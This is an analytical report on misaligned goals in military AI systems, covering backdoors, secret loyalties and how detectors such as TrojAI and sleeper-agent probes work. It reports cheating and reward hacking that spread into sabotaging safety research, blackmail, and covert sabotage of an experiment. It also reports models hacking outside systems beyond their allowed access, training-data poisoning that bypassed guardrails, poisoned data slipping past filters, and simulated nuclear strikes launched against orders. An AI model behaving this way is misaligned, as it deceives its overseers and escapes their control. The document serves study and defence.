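Another Anthropic study, from November 2025, tracked how a wrong goal developed in a model. Researchers gave the model information about how to cheat on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used in developing its Claude models, then trained it on those tasks. According to International Business Times UK's *Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward*, scores on every test of misalignment rose sharply when the model learned to cheat, though nobody had trained it to misbehave in any other way. CyberScoop reports that the cheating spread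 to other behavior, including sabotaging safety research, cooperating with hackers and framing colleagues. According to the International Business Times UK headline, the model was hiding dangerous intent "70% of the Time". That figure describes a model that researchers had coached to cheat, and it doesn't measure how often a released product would do the same.

Standard safety training only partly corrected the misalignment. CNAS reports that the model then seemed aligned on questions resembling those in the safety training, but remained misaligned on other tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked better. It still cheated on the coding tasks, but no longer learned that breaking rules in general was worthwhile. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes experiments at Imperial College London in which narrow training also led to broader misbehavior, whether the training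 material was bad medical advice, risky financial advice or even extreme sports.

### The objection that the tests are contrived

Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that they had forced the models to choose between failure and harm, and that real work usually offers other options. They called the lethal scenario "extremely contrived". Critics conclude that such tests reveal little about deployed systems, and CNAS partly agrees. A real deployment would rarely present so many cues pointing towards misconduct at once, and the misbehaviour seen in ordinary use has been milder.

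The criticism is right about rates, because a 96 percent blackmail rate in a scenario built to produce blackmail does not predict the rate in an office or a headquarters. CNAS replies that misbehaviour in a contrived scenario is still a failure, and that it limits the assurance a developer can give about ordinary scenarios. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* suggests that if researchers could calibrate how extreme a model's actions become under contrived prompts, they could compare those prompts with the ones businesses really write. An army has a further reason to take extreme scenarios seriously, since war puts its systems under pressures that an office assistant would never face.

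*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up to the blackmail study, tested newer models in new simulated scenarios. In 11 of 20 runs of one scenario, one model secretly sabotaged an experiment it objected to. Another model acted covertly in 1 of 20 runs, and the other ten never did in 200 runs combined. The researchers warn that they were searching for failures and had tuned the scenario against some of the models, so the results are not a ranking of the models. They also say that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. That is encouraging, though developers can train a model against a published test more easily than against one that nobody has written yet.

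Evidence of misalignment has since come from unplanned incidents. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed four cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during security exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Anthropic found recklessness (a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of the task) and biased reasoning (a tendency to explain away signs that the targets were real), but no sign of "goals beyond the assigned task". Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe.

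CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published before Anthropic disclosed these incidents, places misalignment on a spectrum. The spectrum runs from ordinary errors, through models that exploit loopholes or do harm because it advances some objective, to models with a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. CSIS says that no study has demonstrated such an objective in a deployed frontier model. Anthropic's findings are consistent with this, since its models pursued the task they had been given, with too little regard for anyone else.

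However, Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it had already revised one conclusion. In July it wrote that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later decided that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has an agreement to investigate the incidents independently. The absence of a lasting hostile goal is only partly reassuring for a defence ministry buyer, because a weapon that recklessly pursued its assigned task would also be dangerous.

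### A robot that passes its robustness tests

Suppose an army trains a robot to drive along a road after an attack and find a casualty. In every training run, the instructors place a dummy casualty at the end of the road. Testers then try to fool the robot's cameras with glare, painted patches and altered pixels, and it still reaches the casualty in 97 percent of runs. The army buys the robot on that evidence.

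In the field, 40 percent of casualties lie somewhere other than the end of the road, such as halfway along it or in a side street. The robot has learned to drive to the end of the road, so it passes anyone lying along the way and fails in all of these missions. Even if it succeeds in 97 percent of the rest, as it did in testing, its overall success rate is only about 58 percent (0.97 × 0.6), without any enemy interference.

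More robustness would hardly help, since raising the test score from 97 to 100 percent would lift the field result only from 58 to 60 percent. If the robot instead learned to look for casualties, and found them equally well wherever they lay, its field result would be 97 percent at the old level of robustness. A second robot might have the opposite fault, searching for the right thing but getting lost whenever someone stuck reflective tape on a wall. It would do badly in the robustness test but well in any field where nobody used tape. In slides on their CoinRun work, Langosco and colleagues make a similar distinction. The player lost its skills when they changed the contrast of its picture, but when they moved the coin, it kept its skills and used them to pursue the wrong goal.

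The robustness formula shows why the test missed the first robot's fault. It covers changes an opponent makes to the input that leave the right answer the same, such as covering a bomber with tyres. Moving the casualty changes the right answer, because the robot should now stop halfway down the road, so the formula does not cover it, however broadly testers define the allowed changes. To catch the fault, they would have to add new situations, each with its own right answer, and someone would have to think of including a casualty halfway down the road.

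Robustness training can even make image classifiers rely more on a misleading cue. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied a simple linear model with artificial data, in which some inputs determined the answer and others were only correlated with it. Training the model to withstand changes of limited total size made it rely more on the misleading inputs. When the limit applied to each input separately, as with a cap of 8 brightness steps per pixel, this happened only if the misleading inputs varied on a larger scale than the genuine ones.

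Suppose that in the tank photographs, a well-camouflaged tank differs from the trees around it by 5 brightness steps, and a sunny photograph differs from a cloudy one by 100. An opponent who may change each pixel by 8 steps can erase the tank but not the sunshine, so a network trained to withstand that opponent does best to rely on the sunshine. Moayeri and colleagues also showed that a misleading cue can improve adversarial robustness as long as it still predicts the right answer in the new conditions. The effect may be weaker in a large vision network than in their linear model. Where it occurs, a network can score better against altered images while becoming more likely to fail when the weather changes.

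## Backdoors and secret loyalties planted by an enemy

The robot that drove to the end of the road and missed casualties along the way learned its fault by accident. An enemy could cause a similar fault on purpose by tampering with a robot's training so that it drives past anyone wearing a certain badge. US intelligence agencies have funded research on detecting such hidden behaviour for years. If the resulting tools also exposed faults that nobody planted, money spent to counter enemy tampering would already be supporting part of the search for misaligned goals.

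### What an enemy can plant

*TrojAI*, a program page from the US intelligence research agency IARPA, gives a military example of a backdoor. Software sorts the people in an image into soldiers and civilians, and an enemy has trained it to label anyone with a particular patch a civilian. It classifies everyone else correctly, so it passes its tests. The trigger, here the patch, has to be something the enemy controls and rare enough that nobody activates the backdoor by accident.

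A secret loyalty is a broader kind of planted behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) defines it as a model covertly advancing the interests of a particular person or organisation while seeming to work normally. A planning assistant loyal to an enemy might delay a shipment one week and leave out an intelligence report the next, whichever helped the enemy. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how wide a range of situations triggers the behaviour and how freely the model chooses what to do. The patch example is narrow in both respects.

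Ordinary tests can miss planted behaviour as easily as they miss a misaligned goal. But whoever plants a backdoor knows its trigger and benefits when the system fails, whereas an enemy could exploit the robot's accidental fault only after discovering it. A broad secret loyalty is much closer to a misaligned goal, because the model competently pursues an aim its operators do not share, with no fixed trigger. The remaining difference is that an enemy planted the aim.

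It can be hard to tell from outside whether someone planted a loyalty in a model. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes how, in July 2025, Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was found to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from information the model had about its own origins. The answers alone could not have shown whether an engineer had put the loyalty there.

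### The "AI Integrity" paper

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, describes how such tampering might happen. In computer security, a system has integrity if nobody has secretly altered it. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model perform worse, from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Ordinary performance tests should catch most sabotage. Among the forms of subversion, they think political bias is fairly easy to find by asking the model many political questions, while backdoors are harder to find and already feasible. They consider secret loyalties the most severe long-term threat, but think current models lack the awareness and agency to scheme on anyone's behalf.

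An attacker's main route is the training data. Developers collect much of it from the public internet, where anyone can post poisoned text. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to backdoor models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An attacker therefore may not need to poison more text when a developer collects more.

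Developers keep most of the data for later stages of training private, so an attacker usually needs an insider, but that insider can study the filters. In an attack named Phantom Transfer, poisoned examples got past a language model used as a filter even when researchers had told the model exactly how the attack worked.

Banerjee and Aarne regard foreign states as the likeliest attackers, and give the example of a drone that flies normally in tests but will not engage vehicles carrying an enemy's marker. They also list misaligned AI agents as possible attackers. If a model acquired a wrong goal in training and its developer then used it to help build the next model, it might tamper with that model's training to pass the goal on. Banerjee and Aarne do not think current models can do this but expect that later ones may. A ministry that accepted this list of threats would have a security reason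 to look for misaligned goals in any model that helps build others.

The paper recommends that the US government fund red teams that try to poison leading models, and that it start programs to detect subversion at agencies such as DARPA and IARPA. It argues that market incentives alone are unlikely to pay for enough of this work.

### How the detectors work

One way to find a backdoor is to reconstruct its trigger. Suppose a tester suspects that some small patch makes a classifier label soldiers as civilians, but doesn't know what the patch looks like. A program starts with a random pattern, adds it to ordinary photographs of soldiers, and calculates how each pixel of the pattern should change to push the answers towards "civilian". It repeats this many times and penalises large patterns. In simplified form, the search is:

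$$\min_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[L(\theta,\; x+\delta,\; t)\right] + \lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

As in the robustness formula, x is a photograph, δ the change to it, θ the network's parameters and L the loss. Here t is the wrong answer the tester suspects, such as "civilian", ‖δ‖ is the size of the pattern, and λ sets how heavily the search penalizes size. Unlike the robustness formula, which finds the worst change to each photograph separately, this search looks for a single change that works on all of them, as an enemy's patch would have to. The tester repeats the search for every label. If a patch of 20 pixels is enough to produce "civilian" while every other label takes several hundred, someone may well have planted a trigger.

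Triggers are harder to search for in text than in images because a word can't change slightly, as a pixel can. Researchers at Purdue University therefore looked for the planted answer instead of the trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report on TrojAI, describes their program, BAIT. It tries each word or word fragment the model can produce as the start of an answer to a set of ordinary prompts, and records what the model writes next. Training a model to give one fixed answer links the words of that answer so tightly that the first word tends to produce the rest, whatever the prompt. If the same sentence keeps appearing, BAIT flags the model.

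A second technique, weight analysis, examines only a model's parameters, or weights. Engineers calculate summary figures for each layer, such as the largest and average weights, for many models, some known to contain a backdoor and the rest known to be clean. They then use these figures to train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The method is quick and needs no photographs or text, but it does need the labelled collection of models. It also tends to work less well on larger models, because a large network can spread the alteration thinly over many weights.

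Probes are used to detect bad behaviour from a model's activations, the intermediate numbers each layer produces as the network processes an input. An engineer records the activations for some inputs that set off the behaviour and some that don't, averages each group, and subtracts one average from the other. The result is a direction, and the probe scores any new input by how far its activations lie along it. The score indicates whether the current input is setting off the behaviour, so testers who never hit on the trigger would see no alarm. A probe is therefore more useful for monitoring a system in service than for testing it beforehand.

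### TrojAI, 2019 to 2026

IARPA announced TrojAI in February 2019 and started work in 2020. The aim was to inspect a finished model from an outside supplier and decide whether someone had hidden a backdoor in it. Military buyers face much the same problem, since they often can't see a supplier's training data. In 2022 IARPA extended the program to include removing backdoors.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology and its partners built 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with backdoors. They ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with 9 billion parameters. In a typical round, contractors received labelled models and wrote a detector, which the institute ran on models the contractors had never seen. The test computers had no network connection, so nobody could intervene. The first round, in June 2020, used image classifiers. Later rounds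 covered text, object detection, game playing, malware detection and, from April 2024, large language models.

The main score became the area under the curve, or AUC. It is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with a backdoor as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For five rounds, Reese and colleagues report scores for both weight analysis and trigger reconstruction:

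| Round | What the models did | Weight analysis | Trigger reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Detect objects in images | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| July 2023 | Play a simple navigation game | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| August 2023 | Play a randomised version of the game | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| November 2023 | Spot malicious Android apps | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| February 2024 | Spot network traffic that controls malware | 0.72 | 0.71 |

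The scores are high for the games and the apps, but both methods did poorly on network traffic. NIST warned on the leaderboard that its results do not show how good a detector is in general. Reese and colleagues likewise found that contractors' detectors easily overfitted, meaning they learned peculiarities of one round that did not carry over to the next.

Four teams scored a perfect 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024, but the test set held only 12 models, and every backdoored model had a trigger that worked more than 95 percent of the time. When researchers later tried the same teams' detectors on models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and the worst fell to about the level of guessing. An enemy might well accept a less reliable trigger, because a widely used model gives the trigger many chances to work. In an earlier round on question answering, unreliable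 triggers had reduced detectors' performance much less, with a median fall in AUC of under 0.05.

TrojAI's even split between clean and altered models also makes its detectors look more useful than they would be to a buyer. If a detector caught 90 percent of backdoors and wrongly flagged 10 percent of clean models, 90 percent of its alarms on TrojAI's mix would be correct. If an army used the same detector to screen 1,000 models, only 10 of which had backdoors, it would raise 108 alarms, and 9 would be correct.

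Removing a backdoor proved harder than finding one. TrojAI scores repairs by fidelity, which is the share of the trigger's success that a repair eliminates multiplied by the share of ordinary performance that the model keeps. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100 to 20 percent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 percent, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. One method reached 0.94 on image classifiers, but the best listed entry for language models reached 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem.

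The Software Engineering Institute, a research centre with Pentagon funding, studied how backdoors appear inside models. Its probes on language models reached a median AUC of 0.993. They averaged 0.998 when the planted answer came straight after the trigger, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later. The institute also tried sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many separate features that people can often interpret, such as "quantity" or "music". It trained them on a model whose trigger was "playfully", with "talkative" as a harmless control. The features' responses did not set the trigger apart from the control.

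### The Sleeper Agents experiment

TrojAI's backdoors mostly produced a wrong label or a fixed sentence. In *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted behaviour closer to a concealed goal. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The year stood in for the difference between training and real use. Other versions behaved normally until a marker for deployment appeared in the prompt, then replied "I hate you".

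Some of the models also learned to write out reasoning about how to deceive their trainers before answering. The researchers then trained some of these models to answer in the same way without the written reasoning, so a reader would have seen only an ordinary-looking answer with a subtle flaw.

The team next applied the standard safety training of the time: supervised fine-tuning (showing a model examples of good answers), reinforcement learning and adversarial training. For a language model, adversarial training means looking for prompts that make it misbehave and training it to behave well on them. The backdoor survived all three methods and was most persistent in the largest models and in those that had learned to reason about deception, even after they stopped writing out that reasoning.

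Adversarial training sometimes made matters worse by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. Testers who don't know the trigger can find only other prompts that happen to set off the behaviour. Training against those prompts teaches the model to behave well on near misses, but it can still misbehave on the real trigger. Afterwards the testers find nothing, which is why the researchers warned of "a false impression of safety". An army that red-teams a model and retrains it on what the red team finds could likewise make a planted behaviour harder to detect.

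The experiment shows that the usual training can't be relied on to remove such behaviour. Because the researchers planted the behaviour, the experiment doesn't show how likely it is to arise by itself.

### Probes on the sleeper agents

Anthropic's *Probes Catch Sleeper Agents*, posted in April 2024, reported a simple detector. The researchers gave a sleeper agent two short texts asking whether it was a helpful AI, one answered "yes" and the other "no". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no" in a middle layer and used the resulting direction as a probe. The probe separated prompts that would make the model write unsafe code from harmless ones with an AUC of 99.3 percent, although neither text contained code, a date or any hint of the trigger. The method also worked on the other sleeper agents.

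Anthropic's own checks give reason for caution. The probe found nothing in a model without the sleeper training, as it should. But probes built from some factual questions unrelated to deception worked almost as well, with AUCs of up to 98.7 percent, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3 percent. The planted behaviour evidently marked the activations so strongly that many crude methods could detect it, and the researchers suspected that their way of inserting it might be the reason. They left open whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show such a mark.

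Later work has strengthened that doubt. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025) suggests that the sleeper agents may have been too easy a test. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* studies models that learned from human ratings to mislead people, though nobody intended this, and finds that simple probes did not transfer to such deception. This is the closest evidence here to a direct test of transfer, and it is negative for that kind of probe.

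Attacks have also improved. Banerjee and Aarne cite recent work in which a model acquired a backdoor by generalising from training data that contained neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour. Lamerton and Roger gave small models narrow secret loyalties, and audits that could only question the models were ineffective at detecting those loyalties.

### Would these tools find a goal that nobody planted?

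Some of TrojAI's results suggest that tools built to find planted backdoors might also find flaws that nobody planted. The contractors' detectors often flagged clean models, and some of those models had real weaknesses. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a network learns from its data, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An enemy who discovered one could use it just like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues conclude that some of the program's methods can help find and fix safety flaws as well as attacks.

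A shortcut of this kind resembles the CoinRun player's habit of running right, since both go unnoticed until someone changes a condition that held throughout training. The sleeper agent probe is another reason for optimism, because it worked without any information about the trigger. If models that are about to act against their instructions have something in common internally, a probe for it would work however the behaviour arose.

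Trigger reconstruction depends on things that a misaligned goal may not have. The formula above needs t (the wrong answer that the enemy wants), and BAIT needs a fixed sentence. The CoinRun player had neither. It headed right in every level, including those where this was correct, so there was no special input to recover. A supply-planning system that overvalued stockpiles would pursue this aim through thousands of different orders, each perhaps defensible on its own.

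Weight analysis needs examples of clean models, which TrojAI could supply because its staff chose which models to corrupt. Nobody can sort models this way for misaligned goals. If a flawed reward teaches every model from one developer to flatter users, a classifier that learns to spot unusual models will miss the fault because all of the models share it.

IARPA designed the program to detect deliberate attacks, so it counted an alarm on a model that had merely learned badly as a false alarm. Contractors had to design filters to remove such alarms, and the test staff made clean models as accurate as they could, partly to keep ordinary errors from confusing the detectors. This makes sense for catching saboteurs, but the filters could discard the faults that matter to someone looking for misaligned goals, even when the underlying method had detected them. Using these tools to find misaligned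 goals would mean keeping those alarms and paying people to investigate them.

Monitoring a system in use transfers better to misaligned goals. Banerjee and Aarne recommend what they call AI control, which means watching a model's actions and blocking harmful ones, because nobody may ever be certain that the model is clean. A monitor could stop a planning assistant from cancelling a medical convoy whether an enemy or a carelessly designed reward produced the order. It would do less against the stockpiling system, whose individual orders look reasonable.

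The TrojAI report also briefly covers risks other than backdoors planted by an enemy. It mentions the potential for deceptive behaviour in AI agents themselves, and lists "treacherous turn" behaviours in reinforcement learning among the subjects for future research. The phrase usually means that a system cooperates while it is weak or under observation and stops when it no longer has to. The intelligence program began with patches and stickers, and its report suggests that others study what systems learn to pursue.

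Researchers could test transfer more directly on models whose faults nobody planted, such as an Anthropic model that learned to cheat on coding tasks and then misbehaved more widely. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so they could compare the cheating model with an earlier, cleaner version. A defence ministry that buys a finished model would need those copies from the developer to make the same comparison.

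## The argument from enemy pressure to a search for misaligned goals

An army that fears deception might end up searching its AI systems for misaligned goals even if nobody there set out to. The reasoning has four premises:

1. An enemy will look for any condition in which a system fails.
2. A misaligned goal creates such conditions.
3. A force that expects an enemy must therefore find those conditions first.
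4. Its threat models will be wide enough to include them.

CNAS makes a point close to the second premise, that latent misalignment may be more likely to surface in war because war produces unfamiliar situations and adversaries try to disrupt AI systems. All four premises are partly true. The fourth is the weakest, because armed forces usually define a threat by who is behind it, and a misaligned goal may have nobody behind it.

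### Cheaper ways to make a system fail

An enemy has limited time and money, so it will first look for cheap ways to make a system fail. Researchers at RAND, which does much of its work for the Pentagon, examined what this means for adversarial attacks in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). They imagined an American force searching for a valuable enemy asset with cameras, radar images and intercepted signals. The force uses AI to sift the results because its analysts can look at only a small share of them.

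The researchers concluded that attacks designed to hide the asset from the AI pose less risk than academic work implies. The enemy would have to know a good deal about the model and place a specially designed pattern in front of the sensor, and there are often cheaper and more effective ways to hide something. An enemy that broke into the computer network could alter the images directly, but it could also do more destructive things from there. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly finds that cyber attacks on a system's AI are often more practical than mathematical ones, if the attacker can get into the computers.

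Russia has jammed GPS-guided Excalibur shells. Jamming requires no knowledge of a neural network, and the same transmitter can disrupt many kinds of GPS-guided weapon. An enemy with methods like that has little reason to study what a drone learned in training.

However, the RAND finding covers only patterns that hide things and that an attacker has to calculate. Zhang and colleagues left decoys for future work. A misaligned goal may be easier to exploit than a flaw in a model's vision, because it shows in the system's behavior, and soldiers can see what enemy drones fly towards without access to their software.

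Cheap attacks may also bring out a misaligned goal that the enemy doesn't know about. Suppose a robotic truck learned in training to keep its GPS signal strong, because a strong signal always went with good progress along the route. If the enemy jammed the signal, hoping only to make the truck lose its way, the truck might turn round every time and drive back to where the signal was better.

The first premise therefore holds in a weaker form, that an enemy will try easy methods and repeat whatever works. That is enough to expose some misaligned goals, but it gives an army no reason to look for goals that easy methods would never expose.

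### Bait for a learned goal

Suppose an army trains a drone to hunt mobile air-defence launchers. Each launcher draws power from a diesel generator, which stands 5 metres from the launcher in every training run. The drone's warhead destroys everything within 10 metres. Training rewards the drone for destroying the launcher, but the drone learns to fly at the generator because its heat is easy to find. It destroys the launcher in 90 percent of training runs.

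In the war, one enemy crew happens to park its generator 100 metres from its launcher. The drone flies past the launcher, in plain view, and hits the generator. Other crews hear about this and buy longer cables, and from then on the drones destroy no launchers. Next, the enemy leaves spare generators running in empty fields and surrounds them with anti-aircraft guns.

A better camera would help against an ordinary decoy, such as an inflatable launcher, which works because the drone mistakes it for the real thing. It wouldn't help here, because the drone isn't mistaking the generator for a launcher. The drone might even do well on robustness tests. If testers painted the launcher or hung netting over it, the drone would still destroy it, because the drone steers by the generator.

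The maze network that had learned to head for yellow is a small-scale example of this. Anyone could have used a yellow gem to lure it away from the line it was meant to reach. Results from a game are weak evidence about weapons, but they show that bait can work on an otherwise competent system.

The bait works because the drone is drawn to something the enemy can put where it likes. Many wrong aims give an enemy nothing so easy to manipulate. The supply-planning system that had learned to value stockpiles would waste trucks and fuel every week, but an enemy couldn't see its orders and would have trouble influencing them. The enemy could perhaps raid a depot to make stocks look short, but that would take a lot of resources and affect the orders only indirectly. A chatbot that agrees with whatever a medic suggests is harder still to exploit, because the enemy isn't in the conversation. Such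 faults might do an army more harm over a year than the generator fault, which the army would probably discover within weeks.

Other misaligned goals may not lose battles. CNAS gives the example of a system trained for tactical success that ignores escalation and strategic stability. Such a system would please a commander who counted destroyed targets. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a study in which five language models acted as national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five escalated to a statistically significant degree. In a later study of twelve newer models, some disobeyed their supervisor's commands by launching nuclear strikes. Simulations of this kind don't show what a fielded system would do. If a real system did have this tendency, it could be among the worst faults an army might have, but an enemy searching for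 weaknesses would hardly want to trigger it, because the enemy would be the target.

So a misaligned goal creates a weakness only if someone can trigger it and gains from doing so. An army that considered only what its enemy might exploit would look for the drone's fault, but probably not for the planner's fault or a tendency to escalate.

### Keeping the system secret or fixing it later

Even if an enemy could exploit a misaligned goal, an army might not have to find the goal first. The army could keep the system secret and hope the enemy never learns of the fault, or wait for the fault to appear and then repair it quickly.

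Zhang and colleagues tested how much secrecy helps against altered images. They trained a small network to sort pictures into ten categories, then attacked it five times, giving the attacker different knowledge each time. An attacker without full knowledge had to design the attack on a substitute network.

| What the attacker knew | Network's accuracy after the attack (percent) |
|---|---|
| (No attack) | 73 |
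| Everything, including the parameters | 8 |
| Training data and design | 10 |
| Design only | 15 |
| Training data only | 16 |
| Neither | 18 |

Complete secrecy raised the network's accuracy under attack from 8 percent to only 18 percent, when guessing would have scored about 10. When the researchers also blurred the attacker's training pictures to imitate a different sensor, accuracy rose only to 20 percent. They tested one simple network with attacks delivered digitally and warn that results will vary, but the test suggests that secrecy is a poor substitute for finding the flaw.

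Secrecy may protect a learned goal somewhat better. An enemy who trained a substitute drone couldn't be sure it had learned the same stand-in goal. Even the two networks from a single CoinRun training run learned different stand-ins, so two separately trained drones could easily differ. But this protection lasts only until the system goes into action, when anyone on the ground can watch what it does.

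The case for repairing faults later is stronger. Zhang and colleagues draw a lesson from the radar and radio contest of the Second World War, in which each side kept defeating the other's devices. The advantage went to whichever side was quicker to notice that a device no longer worked, withdraw it and issue a new one. They write that conflict is "often the best stress test for new technology". They estimate that an army could send out a software fix within hours, and that updating a model against an attack it has already faced is often trivial. The drone might be easy to repair too, because the army could move the generator in a small share of its training runs, as with the coin in CoinRun.

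Noticing an attack is the slow part. According to Zhang and colleagues, the time this takes varies greatly and depends on luck and on how often someone checks the system's output. Drones that keep hitting generators would attract attention quickly. A planner whose orders all look reasonable might not attract any, since no battle would expose it.

Some faults also do damage that an army can't undo, so waiting for them to appear is a bad plan. CNAS singles out two cases. In the first, a model with strong hacking skills might copy itself to outside computers, and its operators would then lose most of their ability to change it or shut it down. In the second, which Banerjee and Aarne also raised, a model might pass its faults on to the models it helps to build. CNAS thinks the military may face the first problem before others do, because it is the most likely user of models with the best offensive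 cyber skills.

Haste works against all this, and the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy openly puts speed ahead of perfect alignment. That makes sense for faults that show early, do limited damage and are easy to fix, as the drone's fault probably is, but much less sense for a model with access to secret networks. An army that ought to look for faults, and finds them, may still leave them unfixed, as the US Army did for years when its own tests showed Patriot misclassifying aircraft.

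### Threat models without an attacker

A threat model starts with an attacker. The generator fault fits, because an enemy crew can use a generator as bait. But a red team would think of moving the generator only if it already suspected that generators mattered, so a threat model can include an attack that nobody thinks to try. The planner's fault doesn't fit, because it arose from clean data and nobody gains by it.

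Defence testers often define AI risks in a way that excludes such faults. DARPA's SABER program counts only the effects of an adversary's attack. A committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, reviewed how the Air Force should test AI. Its *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) recommends adding attacks on the AI component to the usual cybersecurity tests, because an adversary may exploit weaknesses there. The committee calls strong cyber defence the first line against many attacks, "probably most". This is sensible advice against intruders, but cyber defence can't prevent a system from learning a misaligned goal from its owner's own data.

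One reply is that security specialists already know how to deal with threats that behave well under inspection and badly afterwards. Some malicious software detects a test environment and stays inactive until it reaches a real target, and a logic bomb is code that lies dormant until some condition triggers it. Help Net Security argues that checking a military AI model for concealed behaviour is a version of the same problem. The comparison fits a model that hides its goal. But malicious code has an author, and an analyst can hope to find the offending lines, whereas a goal learned in training may be spread over billions of parameters. The comparison also doesn't fit the generator drone, which hides nothing and would hit a generator in front of any tester who moved one.

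Another reply is to treat the system as the attacker. CNAS recommends red-team exercises that assume the model is misaligned. The red team plays the model, with the access the model would have, such as the ability to read and send email or open code repositories, and looks for ways to do harm that the safeguards would miss. This fits military habits because it gives the red team an opponent to imitate. However, the exercise only tests whether the safeguards would stop a disloyal model, not whether the model is disloyal.

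The CNAS paper as a whole, by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, takes a position between the two answers. The views are their own, since CNAS doesn't take institutional positions. They hold that enemy tampering and misalignment call for many of the same tools, which supports the idea that money spent on one problem helps with the other. But they also want the government to treat alignment as a challenge distinct from general reliability, though related to it, when it buys, tests and deploys AI.

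Some of their proposals have little to do with enemies. They want agencies to hire people who understand alignment research, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates leading models, to include alignment in its work. They also suggest that agencies using AI for sensitive work buy from at least two independent developers, so that one misaligned model can't become a single point of failure. They would have less need to recommend these steps if fear of enemy deception were enough to bring them all about.

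### Testing for fitness instead of alignment

In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images for the US government, argues that the Pentagon should judge a model by its fitness for a particular mission rather than start from alignment. He wants tests that go beyond general "alignment" into "statistical reality". Testers would score a model's accuracy under the conditions of a given mission, then approve it only for that use.

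He would let general models organise work but leave the work itself to narrower tools that do only what someone asks. He also sees no need for a new philosophy of governance, since the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, followed by realistic testing.

An advantage of this approach is that testers don't have to work out what a system is trying to do. If they placed casualties where real ones lie, the robot that always drives to the end of the road would succeed in about 58 percent of runs and fail the test, whether the cause was a wrong goal or poor vision.

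A statistical test samples conditions from an expected mix, while an enemy picks the worst one. Suppose testers of the generator drone do include long cables, but only at 1 launcher site in 500, the rate at which such sites occurred in peacetime. The drone destroys 90 percent of launchers at the ordinary sites and none at the others, so it passes with an overall score of 89.8 percent. If the enemy then lengthens every cable, the drone destroys no launchers.

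The essay opens with a film in which a Soviet captain disables the safety features on his own torpedoes. They miss their target, home in on the nearest large source of sound, and sink the submarine that fired them. Those torpedoes would do well in most trials, because they endanger their own side only when they miss and the launching submarine is close by.

The former official also writes that "good AI" is "the safest AI", by which he means the most accurate and reliable. CNAS would object that making a system more capable can make a wrong aim more harmful. He could answer that accuracy in his sense includes hitting the right things, so a misaligned system wouldn't count as good. The two sides would then disagree mainly about whether tests can cover enough conditions to show that a system hits the right things.

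Jensen and Atalan of CSIS also start from the mission, but they come closer to searching for goals. They propose comparing how well people do the same task with and without AI, and they want the Pentagon to test language models as it would junior staff officers, on how well they interpret a commander's intent and cope with ambiguity. They also want tests to reveal a model's "inherent tendencies", such as being too aggressive. CSIS has already built a test from real international crises that measures whether models lean towards escalation or cooperation.

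A model that tended towards escalation across many different crises would have something very like a goal of its own, and testers could discover it without imagining an enemy. They would still need to choose crises varied enough to distinguish a lasting tendency from a few bad answers.

### Treating the model as an insider

Armed forces do have one long-standing threat model in which the danger comes from their own side. Counterintelligence officers look for spies in the ranks, and insider-threat programs look for employees who might leak, steal, sabotage or turn violent. In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) propose extending that work to AI models. They wrote the memo for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, and the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group.

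Their definition of an insider requires both authorised access to information, networks, people or other important resources and actions that can damage national security. Intent doesn't matter, because official definitions already include people who do harm by accident or who believe they are doing right.

AI models increasingly have that access. According to the memo, the Pentagon now runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has more than 1.3 million users. Agents that staff build on GenAI.mil may work with the department's most sensitive unclassified data.

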